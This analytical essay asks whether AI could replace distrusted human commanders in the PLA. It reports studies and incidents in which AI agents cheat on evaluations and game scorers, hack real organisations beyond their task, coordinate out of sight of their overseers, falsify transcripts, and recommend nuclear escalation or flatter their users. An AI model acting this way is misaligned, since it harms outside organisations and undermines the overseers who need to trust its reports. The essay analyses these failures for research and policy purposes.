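A model that gives honest answers 40% of the time before training and 91% afterwards has closed 85% of the gap to complete honesty. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results from several tests, so a method that did very well on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. This made it hard to score well by gaming a single test.

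The methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers' proposals. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score.

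The models in the main experiment were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

After the treatment for each of the ten faults, the small models did worse on a standard test of following precise instructions, a side effect that matters to anyone who wants obedient machines. In five cases the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was small enough to be chance on its own, but all ten went in the same direction. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks, which an army would want to add.

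The method works only on faults that somebody can already measure, and training against a single test did not generalise. Public tests exist for deception and for instructions hidden in a model's input. A ruling party would have to write its own tests of loyalty, and a model could learn, as many officers have, to give perfect answers about following the chairman whether or not it would obey.

### From test models to an army

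These experiments used general-purpose commercial models, mostly writing code or attacking computer networks in situations set up by researchers. None of the models controlled a weapon or served in a chain of command, so a rate such as 29.2% cannot be used to estimate how often a drone would leave its patrol area. A narrow program that recognises ships in photographs cannot open fake accounts, and its engineers can keep it disconnected from outside systems. It can still contain a backdoor or learn the wrong pattern from its training images, but evaluation awareness and persuasive false reasoning require a model that can interpret a situation and plan.

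A machine that replaced a commander would have to do both. The laboratory evidence is therefore a weak argument against a better ship detector but a much stronger one against a "command brain", which is the part of the substitution thesis that a ruler afraid of his officers most needs.

Armies could avoid some of the conditions that produced the worst results. Many of the test tasks were impossible or had vague limits, and the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. A military could write clearer limits and enforce them in hardware, for instance with a missile launcher that will not fire outside a fixed area, whatever command the software sends. But it would have to remove some safeguards itself, because a model for attacking enemy networks is useless if it refuses to do so. War also produces many impossible tasks and unclear limits.

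The best argument for machines is that they can be tested so many times. If a model would disobey orders in one crisis out of a thousand, a tester who runs 500 simulated crises has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After about 3,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. A computer centre might do that many in a night. The calculation assumes that the simulated crises resemble the real one and that the model cannot tell the difference. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers would be guessing at what a real crisis would look like, and the experiments give little confidence that a model could not tell it from a simulation.

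METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had found and shared the evidence, because this suggested that worse tendencies would also be discovered. It would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR says outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell improvement from concealment. In the PLA, the people with that access would report to the same superiors who had ordered the system, and a colonel whose new command model had failed its loyalty test would have to decide whether to report the failure in writing.

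## War games and simulated staff work

Armies test plans and officers in war games before risking troops on them, and they can test machines the same way. The PLA has already given a machine supreme command in simulated wars. Researchers elsewhere have had language models play presidents and their staffs, and recorded what the models recommend and what changes their advice.

### A commander confined to the laboratory

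In May 2024, a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing revealed a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post (*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*) that it has supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but no role outside the laboratory.

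*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), apparently the journal version of the team's work, starts from the problem that the PLA's simulations of joint operations have no commander that can make its own decisions, which makes them hard to run without people. But senior officers are too few and too busy to take part in repeated games, according to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a longer retelling of the newspaper's report.

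Jia's team modelled the program on how experienced commanders decide under pressure. According to Casawi, it searches its memory for similar situations and quickly adapts a plan that is good enough, rather than trying to analyse every option. Its default personality is a calm, seasoned strategist, but the engineers can adjust this. They also limited the size of its memory to imitate human forgetting, so the program discards some of its stored knowledge when the memory is full.

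These flaws make sense in a simulator. A planner trying to predict how a landing on Taiwan would go needs to know what the PLA's actual commanders would do, and a simulated commander who never forgot anything would make the prediction too optimistic. But a program that reproduces commanders' flaws offers little to a leader who wants something better than his generals.

The virtual commander also copies only a general's style of fighting. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* gives Peng Dehuai, who took risks, and Lin Biao, who avoided them, as examples of different styles. Mao Zedong dismissed Peng in 1959 for criticising his policies, and Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. Mao could not have judged either man's loyalty from how he fought. A war game in which the machine holds supreme command cannot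 test its loyalty either, because the machine has no superior in the game and no rival tries to give it orders.

The Party keeps the program in the laboratory because of the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Even a machine that won every simulated battle would be ineligible to command. Chen reports that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, although drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire. According to War on the Rocks, the PLA's newspaper also opposes AI command, arguing that only a human can bear responsibility for war. However, the Party could easily change the rule, since it made it.

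Success in such games may not carry over to a war. The PLA has an older war-gaming system called War Skull, whose second version dates from 2020. Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research has drawn attention to it, but Defense One (2025) notes that War Skull's value in real combat is uncertain, partly because such systems behave unpredictably in complex scenarios.

### Language models as national leaders

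Researchers began running war games with language models soon after the models became widely available. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight imaginary countries. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran all the countries and chose each day from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. All five models showed some form of hard-to-predict escalation, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

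Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, and one had not been trained to follow instructions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

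In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a rule that Payne added to simulate accidents escalated it to all-out war. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but none of them ever did.

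GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It was cautious and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but it won six of eight games when there was one. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but two of six with one.

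In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned this into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted a conventional attack. A leader who had watched GPT-5.2 as his own adviser for those 18 turns would probably have made the same wrong prediction.

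Payne's sample is small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. But a campaign against Taiwan would also have deadlines, set by the weather and by how soon American ships could arrive. A staff that tested its software in exercises without deadlines might learn very little about how the software would behave in that campaign.

### Asking the same question twice

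Payne's 21 games are too few to show how much a model's behavior varies when its situation stays the same. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured this in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country the model advised and, in crisis scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Every model answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

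In the crisis scenarios, each model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. A model's five answers to a prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. DeepSeek was the least consistent model, at 25%, and Gemini the most consistent, at 72%. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Nearly all of these nuclear recommendations were for threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

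Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. Country of origin also explained little. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek were among the most willing to threaten nuclear force, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose nuclear options least often of all eight models.

Some of this variation is easy to deal with. Language models' output is normally partly random, so a staff can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If a model gives its most common advice in four out of five runs on average, and the runs are independent, all five runs will give that advice only 33% of the time, but a majority of the five will give it 94% of the time. Asking a program five times takes little time or money, whereas asking five generals takes an afternoon and reveals to each of them what the leader is thinking about.

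A majority vote over repeated answers doesn't help if the wording of the question changes the preferred advice, because all the answers then shift together. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models of the time for written advice to the US president on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning. Even with randomness turned off, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice, and for most of the models it could alter it more than randomness had.

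The language of a prompt can change how often a model chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The other country had no nuclear weapons, so a launch meant certain victory without retaliation. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning comfortably, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs.

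Touchent then added one sentence to the English prompt for the game the model was already winning, telling it to do all its reasoning in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the sentence told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and Touchent did not test Chinese, so the results are no basis for guessing how a model would advise the PLA. But a drafter could easily add such a sentence to a form without thinking it mattered.

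Most of the other models launched almost regardless of language. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in at least 83% of runs in every version of the game. Jensen and colleagues tested the same two models and found that they hardly ever recommended nuclear use. The results differ because the researchers asked the models different things. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leadership expected it to win, made launching the surest way to win and did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues described crises between real states and included threats short of nuclear use among the options. How often GPT-5.2 "would launch" therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

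When these models launched, they were following their instruction to win. They did win, but they launched even when victory was already certain and destroying the other country added nothing to it. A ruler who wanted only obedience would have to call this a success. Claude's hesitation might have served him better, but he could not have relied on it, because it largely disappeared when someone asked the model to think in English.

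### The person who drafts the question

A leader rarely types his own questions, and their wording can change what some models recommend. In the crisis scenarios, Jensen and colleagues sometimes added two sentences saying the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

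An officer who wanted a more aggressive plan could tell the model that survival was at stake without lying, since it usually is in some sense. He could also try several wordings in private and submit the one that produced the advice he preferred. His chief might trust the recommendation because it came from a machine with no career or faction. The officer's aim would still shape the advice, but the chief would find it harder to see than if the officer had given the advice himself.

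An inspector can check whether the wording of a question affects the system's advice by asking the same question in ten other wordings, or for another country, and seeing whether the advice changes. He can also require a standard form, or have two offices draft the question separately. These checks would take some effort but no new technology. A standard form would, however, make whoever designs it very influential.

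Deciding which answer the inspector should treat as correct is harder. Jensen and colleagues found that, on average across all eight models, 31% of answers included nuclear options when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. This difference may reflect bias, or it may be sound, because states have different doctrines. The team reviewed a sample of the written reasons, and a quarter of those for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model that follows published doctrine is more useful to a leader who means it than to one who published it for foreigners to read.

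### Officers as the standard of comparison

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their 43% figure could be better or worse than a general staff would manage. Generals also change their advice after a night's sleep or under a different chairman, and their consistency can't be measured in the same way, because a general given the same crisis five times would remember it.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is one of the few direct comparisons of models with national security experts, using a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. They report that people and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on which model played and on whether it wrote out a discussion among the players or only listed what they would do. The simulated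 discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. A leader who hoped to replace a quarrelsome staff with one program playing several advisers might get much the same opinion from each of them.

Staff officers also work with incomplete reports. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decisions in 136 scenarios, measured how much models' decisions worsen when information is missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of it hidden and 0.52 with 60% hidden. Every model's performance collapsed when the intelligence was contradictory. In an army whose leaders complain of fabricated training results, a program would often have to choose between an honest report and a false one. Officers would struggle with this too, but some of them know which of their colleagues lie.

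Games of this kind leave out much of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a crisis simulation with three models, does not simulate random events or uncertain information, and it offers its scores for civilian harm only as a way to compare models. No one in a text game is tired or has a son in the landing force, and a model may recognise the game as a test. Payne suggests that the fear Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962 helped to hold them back, and that models may not share it. People in war games may not feel it either, since they know the crisis is not real.

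These games also seldom test whether the machine obeys its own superior. One exception is a 2025 study of 12 models, now old, in simulated settings, as described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Some of the behaviour was plain insubordination, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. Such disobedience would alarm a ruler, but he would at least notice it, whereas he is less likely to notice that an adviser agrees with him too much.

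### How an adviser learns to agree

In a paper that the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* summarises, Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, explains how language models become sycophantic. Models learn from human writing, which tends to be affirming and to avoid confrontation. Developers then ask people to rate the models' answers, and people give higher ratings to answers that match what they already believe. Training then teaches the models to produce more answers like the ones people rated highly.

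A small bias among the raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that people choose the answer that agrees with them 55% of the time when neither answer is better in any other way. A common training method turns such choices into a reward, and adds a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the odds that the model agrees become

odds after = odds before × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

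Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model now agrees 88% of the time, even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement and nobody asked for flattery.

In a hypothetical case, a general has decided to land on a beach he believes is lightly defended, and he asks a model on his staff to confirm that the plan is sound. The reports are mixed. The model has learned that agreement earns approval, so it stresses the reports that support him and mentions the others briefly or not at all. He becomes more confident and asks for details of the landing, and the model assumes in every later answer that the defences are weak. Kwik gives a worse example, in which an assistant tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

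Liu Zhen reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June 2026 the PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat". The newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback, much as Kwik does. It warned that AI could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, and it named command, intelligence and war-gaming as areas at risk. It was right to include war-gaming, because if a sycophantic model both advises on a plan and plays the enemy in the game that tests it, the plan may win because the model favors it rather than because it is sound.

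An article in the army's newspaper suggests that at least some people in the PLA see that a machine can be too agreeable, though it does not show that sycophancy has already damaged a PLA operation.

Sycophancy is excessive compliance, so it is a problem for a leader who turned to machines because his officers did not comply enough. A sycophantic model gives him what he appears to want at the expense of what he needs. In 2017 the commission told the army never to worry Xi, and a sycophantic adviser would follow that instruction even when he needed to hear worrying news. If a leader has engineers train away every objection, he will make the problem worse.

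The result is much like having a flattering subordinate, but the cause is different. An officer flatters because he fears for his post or hopes for a better one, and he may privately know the truth. A program agrees because it was trained on feedback from people who rewarded agreement. This flattery isn't limited to the leader. If a plotter asked whether his plan for a coup was sound, the program might well say yes.

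### What a yes is worth

Suppose 60% of the leader's plans are sound. An honest adviser approves 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 60% to 87%. A sycophantic adviser approves 98% of the sound plans and 85% of the unsound ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 63%. If the leader mistakes the sycophantic adviser for an honest one, he will be 87% confident in approved plans that have only a 63% chance of being sound.

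An inspector can test whether the program merely agrees with the leader by giving two copies the same reports, then telling one that the leader favours the landing and the other that he opposes it. If each copy agrees with the view it was told he holds, the program's approval is weak evidence that the landing is a good plan.

Kwik proposes that developers train models on examples in which someone corrects a wrong assumption, and that they penalise inaccurate agreement. Kwik also proposes that armies teach officers to recognise sycophancy and avoid language that triggers it.

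The training that OpenAI and Apollo used against deception suggests that developers could reduce sycophancy too, but this is only indirect evidence about an AI that advises a general. Penalising inaccurate agreement also requires someone who knows what is accurate.

Suppose a commander states something false and raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects him. When they can check the facts, they prefer the agreeing answer only 10% of the time. When they can't, they prefer it 55% of the time. If they can check a share *c* of the cases, the agreeing answer wins

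0.10*c* + 0.55(1 − *c*) = 0.55 − 0.45*c*

of the comparisons. This falls below one half once *c* exceeds 11%, so a fairly modest amount of checking is enough to make training favour the correction. This is encouraging for armies with good records.

The result is less encouraging for an army with bad records. Suppose that in half of the cases raters check, the records repeat the commander's error because his subordinates falsified them, and that in those cases raters prefer the answer that agrees with him 90% of the time. Raters who checked every case would now prefer agreement and disagreement equally often, and those who checked fewer would still favour agreement. To train an honest adviser, the PLA would first have to get honest reports from the officers it distrusts, or collect the facts without them.

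Teaching officers to ask better questions is cheaper. A commander can ask where a plan is most likely to fail without saying that it is his. This would probably work better for a brigade commander than for Xi, whose opinions on Taiwan and much else are in published speeches. A model trained on them could often infer which answer he would like, however neutrally his staff worded the question.

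## Failures outside the laboratory

Outside war games, automated weapons have killed friendly troops in combat, and in 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that had gone wrong. These cases reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for, but it is hard to separate the machine's behaviour from mistakes by the people who set it up.

### The Patriot missile in 2003

A leader who has read about language models cheating and evading control might choose conventional automation over learned systems, because engineers write its rules by hand and can check them line by line. The American air defence system Patriot is a good test of whether such rules ensure obedience without surprises. In 2003 its software compared the speed, height and course of each object on its radar with written descriptions of known threats, and either recommended firing or, in some settings, fired by itself.

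On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising these missiles were written to cover many types from around the world and did not reflect what Iraq was likely to fire. They were so broad that a jet coming down to land near the battery fitted them.

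The crew's screen showed a symbol for a missile heading straight at them. Their equipment sent a radio signal requesting identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's own equipment had failed. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked some identification codes and the wider picture of air traffic that a headquarters could have given them. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

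On 2 April a Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). A headquarters believed a missile was coming and ordered the launchers to be ready. It did not order anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to start the attack.

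The Patriot system executed its rules correctly and had no goals of its own, but the rules did not fit the situation. The assumptions that the people who wrote the rules made about which missiles an enemy would fire and how many friendly aircraft would be nearby mattered as much as the rules themselves.

A rule for identifying missiles can be accurate in one war and dangerous in another, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the enemy fires. Suppose the software flags 99% of real anti-radiation missiles and one friendly flight in 10,000. If the enemy fires one such missile for every 100 friendly flights, about 99% of the alarms are correct. If it fires one for every 100,000, only about 9% are correct. In 2003, Iraq's air force did not fly, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. A US Defense Science Board task force pointed out in 2005 that Patriot units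 had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected.

The same task force credited Patriot with succeeding at its main job. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly destroyed every one. People alone could not have reacted fast enough to do this. But the task force criticised Patriot's operating method, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

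Conventional automation has one large advantage over a learned system. The British inquiry could identify the rule the Tornado had triggered, and engineers could narrow it. Investigators of a trained model can usually find only evidence of what makes a fault more or less likely. A ruler who wants machines he can correct therefore has good reason to use hand-written rules wherever they work. Engineers can write such rules for a missile's flight. They have had much less success writing rules to recognise a camouflaged truck, and nobody knows how to write rules to judge whether a deputy's order is part of a coup.

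### Marines in a cardboard box

Learned systems can recognise things that nobody can describe in rules, but they may fail when those things look unfamiliar. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system for detecting approaching people. US Marines spent six days walking in front of it so that engineers could improve it. The next day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The engineers had trained the system on people walking, and none of these five was walking in the usual way.

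This is an anecdote from a DARPA official about a system that is now old, and the engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data. But the Marines needed only a day and no technical knowledge to find gaps that remained after a week of work, and an enemy would keep looking for more after each repair. A human sentry might miss a man in a good camouflage suit, but would be unlikely to ignore an approaching cardboard box with giggling coming from inside it.

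### Machine vision over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence, much of it favourable to military AI. Small attack drones often lose their radio link near the end of a flight, because of jamming or because they drop below the horizon. With newer software, the pilot chooses a target while the video feed still works, and the drone then tracks it and steers itself the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

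If each drone has an independent 15% chance of hitting, a unit needs 15 drones to be at least 90% sure of a hit, compared with two if the chance is 75%. The gain is much smaller when the initial hit rate is higher. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43% of his unit's sorties hit the intended target, almost always without such software. Raising that rate to 75% would still cut the number of drones needed from five to two.

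Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 used a similar mixture. Operators flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Developers had reportedly trained the software on pictures of old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and American officials estimated about 20, which would be a major success by either count. The task suited a learned system unusually well because the targets were large, were parked on known airfields and looked like the museum's aircraft.

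Cheap countermeasures can make that resemblance less reliable. Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A person can still recognise the aircraft in a picture, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made this hard for many image-recognition models.

These results support giving machines the last stage of an attack, because it is short and somebody has already chosen the target. They provide very little evidence about replacing the officer who chose it. A hit rate also leaves out what the drone struck when it missed its target. A drone that loses a tank behind a barn and locks on to a tractor counts the same as one that falls in a field, although the first failure is worse for the farmer and for a government trying to keep control of a war.

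### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to be alone

The evidence about machines that plan comes from outside warfare. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task in a closed environment, and switched off the filters that block such work in its products. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents were told that only one kind of solution to each task was allowed and that any other would fail.

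Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and noticed traces of one another on a server they all used to fetch software. On 8 July one agent left a request for help there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They broke into parts of the systems that run its service and copied four private collections of its code. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93%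 of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR concludes that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. The attack was not an attempt to gain power or money. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They did not submit those answers, because they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer reached by a forbidden route. They could have cheated successfully on the first night, but instead they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running.

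OpenAI gives a somewhat different motive, saying the agents were looking for solutions online, but the two accounts overlap. METR used software to label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

This complicates the earlier argument for frequent audits. Such audits make honest work the best choice only if the agent can do the task honestly. An agent that cannot do the task and expects an audit gains most by defeating the auditor. A commander who has no spare parts for his engines is in much the same position.

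### A faction without grievances

The agents at OpenAI had not formed a faction on the evening of 8 July, but by the next morning they were exchanging hundreds of messages and dividing up the work. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to gather information for the others.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task. One explained why it would go ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

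None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none that tried. Plots among human officers are much more likely to leak. If each of 700 conspirators independently had only a 1% chance of informing on the others, the chance that nobody would inform would be less than one in a thousand. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so if one stays silent, the other 699 may too. A ruler who relies on informers, as most rulers who fear coups do, would have to build them separately from the other agents and keep them from joining the plot.

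The agents also took orders from one another. Nobody had put any of them in charge, but one handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. One agent, asked to sacrifice its own task, reasoned, "We should obey collective." For most of the period, the agents could not confirm who had written a message on the board. Some began signing messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another, but at least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

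The agents accepted direction from a source that had no authority over them, which is a problem for a ruler worried about who controls his machines. At least part of the explanation is innocent. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to unofficial channels. The orders on the board also mostly served a goal the agents already had, and the agents might have resisted more if ordered to attack their own operators for no purpose. But an army would also want its machines to cooperate, and would have trouble teaching them to do so only through approved channels.

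The attack would have been harder in OpenAI's ordinary products. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. It also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for, but a reduction that large is hard to dismiss. The results suggest that much of the danger came from how OpenAI had set up the test.

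The company also traced some of the behaviour to its training. Its staff searched old records and found that agents had earned rewards for getting past obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time.

### Records the agents tried to alter

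METR could reconstruct much of the affair in six days at OpenAI's offices because it had long records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. No inquiry into a conspiracy of 700 officers could establish as much in that time.

However, the agents had been trying to falsify the record. METR found small alterations in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs METR found in the transcripts it received. Both agree that the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. The alterations METR found were obvious tests. METR thinks a successful large-scale forgery is unlikely, but says it could have missed one.

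The records were also too long for people to read. METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went uncorrected for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that they lied but could not rule it out. A security service investigating an automated army would face the same choice between reading a small part of the evidence itself and trusting AI of the same make as the systems it was investigating.

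### Where the operators went wrong

Two more incidents came to light within days of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and they are useful because their operators made different mistakes.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking exercise that AISI had deliberately connected to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but he refused the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but says that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

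AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. But the error does not explain all of the behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

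At Anthropic, the operators told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). In fact, a mistake in another company's test environment had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

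An agent that attacks a real computer because its operator told it the computer was simulated is in roughly the same position as the Patriot battery, because both carry out instructions where they do not apply. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued, getting as far as a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model stopped when it recognised the same thing. Mythos 5, which had convinced itself that everything was simulated, published a harmful package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour.

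The models responded to the same kind of operator error in three different ways, and only the research model did what a careful officer would have done. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance or to how clear the evidence was, and the research model might have continued on another run. Anthropic has since added a similar test to its pre-release checks.

The two kinds of fault are easier to tell apart at OpenAI. OpenAI made the tasks too hard, let supposedly isolated agents share a server and, as described below, restarted the tests after a serious warning. But the agents had clear instructions about which solutions would count, and wrote that their actions were out of scope. Unlike the simulated attacks that AISI later staged with GPT-6 Astra, this attack had a real victim.

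### How long nobody noticed

| What the agents did | Began | Operator noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged notes without permission during training at OpenAI | 12 May | 26 May | An internal team saw it |
| Took control of OpenAI's shared software server | 26 June | 27 June, but the extent only on 5 July | Security alarms, the second after the server had failed |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 to 20 July | An alarm about other activity, on OpenAI's own systems |
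| Acted against outsiders in AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | An alarm about unusual outgoing data |
| Broke into three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April | After 23 July | A review of old records |

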